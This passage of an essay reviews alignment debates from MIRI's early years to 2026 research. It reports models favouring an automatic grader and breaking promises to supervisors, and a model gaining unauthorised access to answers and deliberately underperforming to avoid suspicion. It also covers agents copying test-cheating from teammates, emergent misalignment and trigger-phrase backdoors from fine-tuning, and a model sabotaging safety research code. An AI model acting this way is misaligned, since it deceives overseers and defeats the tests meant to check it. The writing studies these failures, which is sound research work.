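MIRI's earlier texts support part of each account. In *The Value Learning Problem*, which Barnett dates to 2016, Soares warned that a formal specification might fit human intentions poorly. He also wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". MIRI called a solution to value learning "vital" in its 2014 agenda. In the 2017 talk, Soares said that most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and making sure the AI's search for plans used the result. So MIRI did think that specifying values was hard, as Barnett says.

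But the claim that caring is harder than understanding predates GPT-4. The 2014 agenda made the point with its comparison to contraceptives. At the 2013 meeting, according to the transcript MIRI published, Yudkowsky expected only 10% of the work to go into getting the AI's rule for forming goals right. The other 90% would go into building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working while the AI improved itself.

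MIRI was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. Yudkowsky predicted in 2013 that commercial AI would "stay well below human levels of abstraction". He also doubted that an AI would pick up moral categories just by learning about the world, such as whether Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state, counted as a person. Steinhardt disagreed, saying that an AI would form such categories if only to predict what people do, although nothing would make it act on them. Language models learned moral categories from predicting human text, much as Steinhardt expected. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen such good language ability so early.

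This mistake affected MIRI's choice of research. If AI learned to understand language only just before it became dangerous, nobody would have time to use that ability for alignment. Barnett suspects that this is partly why specifying goals looked so hard. Yudkowsky counts language models as a small piece of good news, because English sentences might come to play a central part in an AI's thinking, but he considers the success of deep learning in general much worse news, because deep learning is so opaque. He also doubts that human moral talk contains the values designers would most need an AI to have, such as accepting correction and having little impact, because people do not have those values themselves. Another participant objected that people write about these ideas, so a model can learn them from text.

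Some of those who replied to Barnett thought current models did care about people's preferences, in some sense. One of them, Vojta Kovarik, said that the problem had always been to make powerful AI care robustly. He said he would change his mind if nobody could trick models into breaking their rules, even without extra filters on their inputs and outputs. Another participant asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts preferences rather than having them. Researchers have since begun to answer a narrower version of that question with experiments.

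### Models that follow the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic process called a grader scores what a model produces. A model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, worked as follows:

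1. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and training manuals, set in a world where the grader prefers one style of code. It wrote as many again in which another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. The team trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies did the same programming tasks, and the team compared how often each used a given style.

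The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that neither was the right answer. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so they gave the models no behavior to imitate. If both copies write in whichever style they believe the grader likes, they are following the grader.

The opposing party is essential to the design. The method failed in an early version, where the documents gave only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it.

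The team converted each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and subtracted one copy's value from the other's, so that tasks where a style is common could be compared with tasks where it is rare. A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The team first tried the measure on three models it had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The measure identified the right party in most cases, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

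The team then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed it. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and European law against one another.

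Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped these preferences, it broke it 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. In a test of whether the model would falsify reports, the difference between the two sets of documents was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

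In the 2013 argument about smiles, Amodei and Steinhardt doubted that an AI with a detailed understanding of people would pursue such a crude goal. The late o3 checkpoint sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated any broken promise as a failure, then broke the promise because it expected the grader to run tests. It chose the proxy even though it understood the conflict, so on this point the experiment supports Yudkowsky.

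It does not show that every model becomes like this. The checkpoints never had the safety training that released models get, and the team had to implant false beliefs to bring the behaviour out. The early checkpoint was also much less sensitive to the grader, which suggests that the tendency depends on how much reinforcement learning a model gets and of what kind, both of which researchers can change. Training that teaches cheating makes the tendency worse. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding style. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

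Tests of good behaviour become less informative if a model is trying to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognised a test and sided with users because they thought the test rewarded that answer. They also report, from Anthropic's documentation, that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases include some of the behaviour Yudkowsky warned Hibbard about in 2003, but they do not yet show what such models would do with more power.

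### Cheating that spreads between agents

Yudkowsky's more general point in 2013 was that good behaviour in one setting is not representative of behaviour in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School gave about 20,000 AI agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. The only way to pass was to cheat by writing code aimed at the test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

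Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams whose members could read a shared record of one another's submissions. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A developer who tested only single agents could have measured their cheating rate accurately without learning how often they would cheat in teams.

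Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled "rejected". A warning from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that agents may treat acceptance as permission. In support of this, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated with no example to copy when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who had an empty record and were not told this. The second is that agents may copy a cheat because the record shows them that it works when no honest solution does. That would explain why so many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. This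 explanation is less alarming because it doesn't require any change in what the agents are trying to do.

The habit carried over to new problems only sometimes. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 32% cheated on it if their first record had also been empty, but 70% did if they had seen a cheat accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

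Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against ranking companies on this basis, because another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Still, the result shows that a model can keep behaving well when its setting changes. The study also gives some support to Steinhardt's view that such failures show up long before systems become dangerous, since Vaid found this one using some faulty tests and a shared file.

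### Question-answering systems and the use of AI to build AI

Ten years after the 2013 meeting, hundreds of millions of people could use the kind of question-answering system that Steinhardt and Amodei had thought plausible. Yudkowsky had put a version without goals fifty years after a safe AI with goals, so by his schedule nothing like GPT-4 should have existed in 2023.

However, the systems that arrived do not match what either side described. Steinhardt had imagined systems that would look up answers to questions, but language models learned to answer them from text, which fits his broader view that statistical methods would scale better than logic. It is harder to say whether language models lack goals. In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant argued that a model only produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and that any goals belong to the software that runs it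 repeatedly. Højmark and colleagues' results make this argument hard to maintain for models after long reinforcement learning, since the behaviour of these models depends on what they believe will earn reward.

Yudkowsky was more accurate in expecting AI to help build more powerful AI, which Steinhardt had played down. Writing software is now one of the main uses of language models, and AI developers use these tools themselves. Vaid cites a study in which 37.2% of conversations with one AI assistant concerned computing and mathematical work. Yudkowsky's further claim, that a system able to do design work must have goals of its own, remains unresolved.

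### Adding safety to a model that already exists

The founders' view is wrong as a description of current language models. Developers ignore two of its premises by giving the model no explicit, unchanging goal and by adding safety afterwards. They first train a network only to predict text, then use RLHF and similar methods to make it helpful and harmless. This works well enough for GPT-4 to follow most users' intentions.

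Yudkowsky's position in 2013 was more flexible than his early essays suggest. When Amodei asked whether he would put a learned vision system into a safe AI, he was basically happy to, provided it was used only for perception. He became nervous when a learned component chose actions, especially actions that changed the AI itself. His position assumes that designers can keep the part that learns about the world separate from the part that decides what to do. In a language model the same network does both, so some researchers doubt that his distinction between predicting preferences and having them applies to these models at all.

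Some evidence also suggests that safety training added late may be shallow. If a model mainly acts to satisfy its grader, punishing bad behaviour may only teach it what graders look for in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They call this support preliminary. The finding is a reason to doubt that current methods will work on much stronger models, but it does not show that adding safety later is impossible.

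### How much of a network researchers can read

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought neural networks could not easily be made transparent, whereas in 2013 Amodei and Steinhardt thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. Researchers can now read a good deal of a model's internal state. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how a Claude model found the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The network first produced activity representing Texas, then the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. But their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

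A probe is a simpler tool, a small detector that researchers train to recognise one particular idea in a network's activity. Højmark and colleagues describe two such results from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal activity that distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from those that were not. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the activity helped cause its behaviour. But a probe finds only what its makers thought to look for, and researchers still dispute which parts of a network carry meaning.

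When current models write out their reasoning before answering, they come close to Amodei's 2013 proposal for an AI that prints its internal state. This written reasoning has exposed a lot of misbehaviour, including most of the examples above, but it is incomplete. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In at least 7% of cases, they therefore took such actions without reasoning openly about the grader.

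Researchers can understand more of what happens inside neural networks than Yudkowsky expected, but less than his critics hoped. He concluded that designers must understand an AI before they can make it safe, and no one understands language models that well. Companies have deployed them anyway, so far without the catastrophe he fears, though he never claimed that weak systems would cause one.

### Gradual progress and sudden jumps

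Progress so far looks more like what Hanson expected in 2008 than what Yudkowsky feared. Several companies have models of similar ability, and each generation has improved on the last without one project taking over. Language models also learned human concepts without the sudden jump that Yudkowsky expected in 2013.

Yudkowsky said at the same meeting that he would be much more optimistic if AI caused a series of gradually larger disasters that people could plot on neat charts. Højmark and colleagues' measurements provide a small-scale version of such a chart, showing a dangerous tendency growing over one training run while it is still harmless. By his standard, this is reason for some optimism if people act on the warning.

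In 2018, Christiano predicted that progress would be gradual, with world economic output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Neither has happened, since doubling takes more than twenty years at recent growth of about 3% a year, so the forecast is still open. AI progress became faster in 2026, but this does not settle whether progress will be gradual, because Christiano also expected it to speed up. The disagreement is about what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving AI, and years of steady progress before that point are weak evidence about what comes after.

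### How MIRI changed course

From November 2021 MIRI published long online conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him. Soares moderated them, and the participants included Ngo, Christiano and Karnofsky. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, everyone except Yudkowsky was anonymous, and he asked the others to give their own thoughts instead of guessing at his. MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project reflected its interest in language models that reason in readable text.

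MIRI did not conclude from any of this that its critics had been right about alignment. In 2024, it turned to policy and closed its agent foundations team. One reader who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time, given how fast AI was advancing. The same reader wondered how staff hired for technical skill would adapt to persuading governments.

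MIRI's leaders gave up on finishing the theory in time, but on their book's website Yudkowsky and Soares still defend the belief behind it, that people could come to understand intelligence. The plan was for a small team to work out the theory before anyone built the AI, and it has failed in practice because the AI is arriving first. That failure is little evidence of whether the theory is possible or whether a superintelligence would be safe without it.

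### The claims and the evidence so far

| Claim | Who held it | What the evidence supports by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful AI is safe only with an explicit goal that never changes | Yudkowsky | Wrong for current models, which have no such goal; open for much stronger ones |
| Neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent | Yudkowsky | Partly right: researchers can trace some computations and detect some ideas |
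| Examining the internal state of a question-answering AI should not be too hard | Amodei and Steinhardt | Partly right, for the same reason |
| Designers cannot add safety to a finished design | Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser | Wrong for ordinary behaviour today; late safety training may be shallow |
| A self-improving AI may pass human ability very quickly | Yudkowsky | Open; progress before that point has been more gradual than he expected |
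| A small team should finish the theory first | Yudkowsky | Failed as a plan; the value of the theory is unknown |
| A superintelligence would understand human values without caring about them | Yudkowsky | Untested, but some current models knowingly choose the grader over their developers |
| AI would not grasp human concepts well until shortly before it became dangerous | Yudkowsky and others at MIRI | Wrong |
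| An AI would learn moral categories in order to predict people | Steinhardt | Right |
| An AI that understands what pleases people is unlikely to pursue a crude proxy | Amodei and Steinhardt | Wrong for at least one model without safety training |
| Good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about a very different one | Yudkowsky | Right for several models in Vaid's experiments; Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception |
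| People could plausibly build question-answering systems | Amodei and Steinhardt | Right, though such systems may not be free of goals |
| AI below human level will have no huge effect on how people develop later AI | Steinhardt | Looks wrong |
| Researchers should leave many hard problems until they have AI they can experiment on | Karnofsky | Right that such experiments teach a lot; open whether enough time remains |

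## Ideas the experimental field itself passed over, 2020 to 2026

After 2020, many researchers who experimented on neural networks still pictured an AI as one agent with one goal, thought single neurons could not be interpreted, and assumed nobody could slow AI development. Each of these beliefs discouraged work that people later took up.

### Language models as imitators of characters

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of a text, but it could write as a smuggler or a scientist and drop each character when the text moved on. A researcher who writes as Janus worked out what this meant for alignment in the 2022 essay "Simulators".

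Janus compared the trained network to the laws of physics, which govern everything a scheming politician does but are not a politician and do not share the politician's goals. Likewise, the network is a rule for continuing text, and the rule produces characters. It can produce a character who plans and lies, but it will just as readily produce another with the opposite goal, or a plot twist that ruins the first one's plan. Alignment theorists had usually assumed, without saying so, that the trained system and the agent were the same thing. That assumption was natural in the 2010s, when reinforcement learning, which trains a system to reach a goal, seemed the most likely route to general AI.

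On this view, training a chatbot mostly selects one character, or persona, from the many the network can already imitate. A participant in the discussion of *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* described the network as starting with a probability for each persona, which further training then shifts. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the writer of the chatbot's lines is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that each new training example is three times as likely to come from a malicious writer as from a well-meaning one. Ten examples multiply the odds of malice by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which raises them to about 600 to 1 in favour of malice. Nobody thinks a network does this sum explicitly. On this model, though, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could bring in a malicious persona's other habits, but should do so only when the examples imply a bad character.

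### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, 2025) described an effect of this kind. The team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

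The control experiments matter most for the persona idea. In one, the training answers contained the same kind of insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. That model stayed well behaved on other tasks. Since the code was equally bad, the difference must come from what it implied about whoever wrote it. Another model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared, and it gave misaligned answers only after the same phrase.

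The persona idea did not predict the discovery, though. The team came across the effect by accident, and the researchers it surveyed before publishing found the results very surprising.

Later experiments tested the idea more severely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team led by Miles Wang compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training and identified a pattern that is normally strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage.

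*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that was allowed to learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. The model then misbehaved in other ways. When asked to help with safety research code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The team repeated the training after changing one line of the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost always, but its other misbehavior fell by 75–90%. Unlike a simple theory in which bad acts lead to more bad acts, the persona idea predicts this drop, because someone who cheats with permission need not be a bad person.

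### Stories about AI in the training data

If a model learns from its training text what an AI is like, decades of writing about treacherous machines might make it more treacherous. Berglund and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this mechanism in *Taken out of Context*. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which always replies in German. The training text included no conversation in which Pangolin did so. When a model then had to answer as Pangolin, it could reply in German, provided it had seen the description in many wordings. Højmark and colleagues had to guard against this effect in their experiment on graders.

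Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this worry directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI behaving well or badly, and then had the models choose between aligned and misaligned actions in written scenarios. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Training the models to be assistants afterwards weakened both effects but did not remove them. The models were small and picked from a list of options, so the result is better evidence that such text matters than of how much it matters in a large model acting on its own.

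### Can anyone refute a persona explanation?

The participant who called persona work unfalsifiable also thought that ordinary safety work at AI companies did more good, because today's models may soon help to build their successors. The charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair. If the insecure code had not changed GPT-4o's broader behavior, a supporter could have said that its helpful persona was too well established to shift, since nobody had stated in advance how many examples that should take. But the security-class control and the changed line about cheating could each have produced evidence against the persona idea, and neither did.

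The idea may also explain less about models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning. The late o3 checkpoint did whatever it predicted an automatic grader would reward, and no character in human writing obviously behaves that way.

The persona idea comes close to passing all four tests. It was available by 2020, when GPT-3 could already imitate many characters, and Janus published it in detail two years later. Researchers could have fine-tuned a model on insecure code well before 2025, although the effect is weaker in less capable models and might have looked like noise. The shared assumption is also easy to identify, because theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers both thought in terms of an agent and its goal. The assumption did not keep everyone from using personas. In 2021 Anthropic made a model more helpful just by showing it invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant,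 and a participant in the discussion of Ngo's post rejected his suggestion that the company was only then adopting the idea. But few people were studying what could change a persona, even though many were using them. A shared assumption best explains that gap of about three years. Money better explains the neglect of the pretraining experiments, which require training several models from scratch.

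### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, as a perceptron does, but it outputs a number, called its activation, instead of a yes or no. To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This worked for some neurons and failed badly for others. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

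The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. *The Story So Far*, a 2026 account of the field, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together might represent "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons have only three such pairs, but a hundred have 4,950. When a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons are active, including the pair for bread, so the scheme works best for concepts that rarely occur together. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a more compact version that uses degrees of activation to fit five concepts into two neurons.

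If networks work this way, reading neurons one at a time is hopeless, and researchers have to find the combinations first. For this they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the activity of the first. The network that Hinton described in his 2007 lecture copied images through a narrow middle layer, but this one has a very wide middle layer in which only a few units may be active at a time. Call the original activity *x*, the copy *x̂*, and the activations of the middle units *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of which can be negative. In the basic version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

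‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the copy. The second grows as more units become active, and λ sets its weight. Each unit adds one fixed pattern, or "feature", to the copy, and researchers hoped that each feature would represent one concept.

The case against interpreting networks through individual neurons looked strong in 2023. Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it did. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further reasons for the move away from neurons: networks seemed to represent a concept differently from one layer to the next and to spread each fact over many neurons.

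Even so, the evidence was more mixed than the conclusion suggested. In the same year, other researchers found a neuron that responded only to French text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* pointed out that a neuron with two meanings does not prove superposition. Suppose one neuron's activation is *A* + *B* and another's is *A* − *B*, where *A* and *B* measure how strongly two concepts are present. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but this is not superposition, because there are no more concepts than neurons. Adding the activations and halving the result gives *A* exactly.

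### What sparse autoencoders achieved

Sparse autoencoders did find features that people could understand. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of them from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in every conversation and said it was the bridge. The OpenAI team that studied emergent misalignment used a sparse autoencoder to find the model's internal pattern for dubious characters, so the method contributed directly to the best evidence for personas.

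But the copies were poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity with a sparse autoencoder's copy reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a computation through several layers requires a copy at each, which may reduce performance further. Sparse autoencoders can also produce sensible-looking features from an untrained network with random weights, so a feature that makes sense to a person is weak evidence that the network learned it.

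Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after testing them on a practical task. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including users whose requests differed from the training examples. An ordinary probe trained directly on the network's activity did this almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few of the sparse autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided its time was better spent on other work. Late that year, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the company was also pulling back from some of its other work on the inner mechanisms of networks. Anthropic kept the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable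 tool in June.

### The return to neurons

*The Beauty of Something Grown* recounts that Cammarata had come away from interpretability "pessimistic" about its future. In October 2026, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published an essay arguing that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he looked again at the pictures that activated the cat-and-car neuron and saw that they all contained a V shape. He also retrained InceptionV1 with design changes that engineers had since adopted for other reasons. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data.

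Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that start detecting related things as they learn. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of examples might call the mixture arbitrary. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", he estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

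The figures of 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, as AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *I Can See Everything*. They come from different models and use different standards for having understood a neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model the 2023 project studied. The model has not changed since then, so the difference must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

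Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about a password-cracking program and about the Gospels. In both, it makes the model more likely to write "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts involved many neurons, but mostly ones whose meanings related to the fact.

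Another test of an explanation is whether it predicts anything. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and briefly describe each one. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, the pieces into which models divide text. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

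Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. He also worries about completeness, because neurons with innocent meanings could still do something dangerous in combination. This matters more for safety than the percentages do, because someone who understands 97% of a network's neurons can still miss a plan that runs through the other 3%, or one that shows only in how the 97% combine.

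Size is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the network they studied while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Within a family of models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person cannot follow that many, so reading a whole network this way depends on AI doing most of the reading.

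Early results on practical uses are modest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons chosen by their meaning to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by further training.

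Missing tools best explain why researchers neglected neurons in language models. In 2023 the OpenAI project had GPT-4 describe each neuron once, from examples of its activity, whereas today's agents can form a guess, test it and revise it thousands of times. The assumption about superposition still did some harm. Researchers could have looked again at the cat-and-car pictures without new tools, and Cammarata says he had seen them hundreds of times. He had also helped propose the branching explanation in a 2021 paper, but people forgot that passage. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computations can be described in as few parts with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, and that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that researchers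 could understand their systems as they built them.

The loss to the field was limited, because some researchers kept studying neurons throughout and sparse autoencoders also produced useful results. Whether the fourth test is met depends on the purpose of studying neurons. They are more readable than most people believed, but nobody has yet used them to make a model safe. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its earlier aim of reverse-engineering entire networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on catching and diagnosing misbehaviour in current models, partly because the newest models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

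### The belief that nobody could slow AI development

For years, people with different views on how to align AI mostly agreed that it was pointless to ask the world to build it more slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if research in general continues, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, but he favoured delaying dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Christiano's 2016 case for prosaic alignment included the standard objection to restraint, that a few developers who broke an agreement might overtake everyone else. Many people concluded that careful researchers should join the race to build AI, or at least help the leading developers.

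In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, found it odd that people who feared a machine might kill everyone would try to build a safe one first rather than try to stop anyone from building the dangerous one. She thought they had dismissed the second option without examining it, often because they pictured a worldwide ban. Smaller steps can also slow a technology. Researchers can decline to work on it, funders can put their money elsewhere, and professional bodies can agree on precautions. She also listed technologies that societies had held back, sometimes for poor reasons. For example, American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about half a million people a year.

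Grace also disputed that AI is an arms race in which each side does best by going faster. Whether it is depends on the stakes. In an invented example, a safe AI is worth 1 if your side builds it and 0.6 if a rival does, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If you go slowly, you have a 30% chance of finishing first, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. If you race, your chance of finishing first rises to 60%, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 40%.

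- Going slowly is worth 0.8 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58.
- Racing is worth 0.6 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.50.

In this example, racing is a mistake even though it doubles the chance of winning. But if a rival's safe AI is worth only 0.1, going slowly has an expected value of 0.30 and racing has 0.38. The case for racing therefore needs evidence about how bad a rival's victory would be and how much danger haste adds, and people often took both for granted.

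Grace's argument faces serious objections. Few of the technologies on her list offered as much military and commercial power as AI does. A pause could also backfire, because if chips kept improving during it, developers might advance very suddenly when it ended. The first big attempt at a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company stopped.

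The appeal for restraint later came from inside the industry. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. By December their employers were discussing what those tools could be. As Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published a second essay on pacing, with a five-part plan for legislation, and OpenAI proposed perplexity as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Any agreed limit on AI's abilities needs a measure like this that other parties can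 check.

Researchers could have started much sooner on tools for verifying limits on AI training. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit described how AI chips might store occasional snapshots of a network during training, so that inspectors could later check whether a developer had kept to agreed limits. Little in that proposal depended on language models as capable as today's. The belief that restraint was infeasible helped keep it infeasible, because few people will work on verifying an agreement they think nobody will ever make.

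A shared assumption therefore best explains why the field neglected slowing down, and it probably reduced the field's work more than either of the technical assumptions did, since very few people elsewhere were studying how to pace AI. Politics also mattered, because before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a campaign would have had to persuade governments to restrain a technology that most voters had never used. Slowing down does not yet pass the fourth test, because although the events of 2026 have shown that AI companies and their staff will ask for restraint in public, they have not shown that rival companies and governments can agree on it and keep to it.

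## How the experimental consensus formed and how concentrated research is

A shared assumption does little lasting harm if someone in the field keeps working without it. For example, a few researchers kept studying single neurons while most of their colleagues thought it hopeless. Whether alignment research still has this protection depends on how its people and money are spread across different approaches.

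### What the consensus holds

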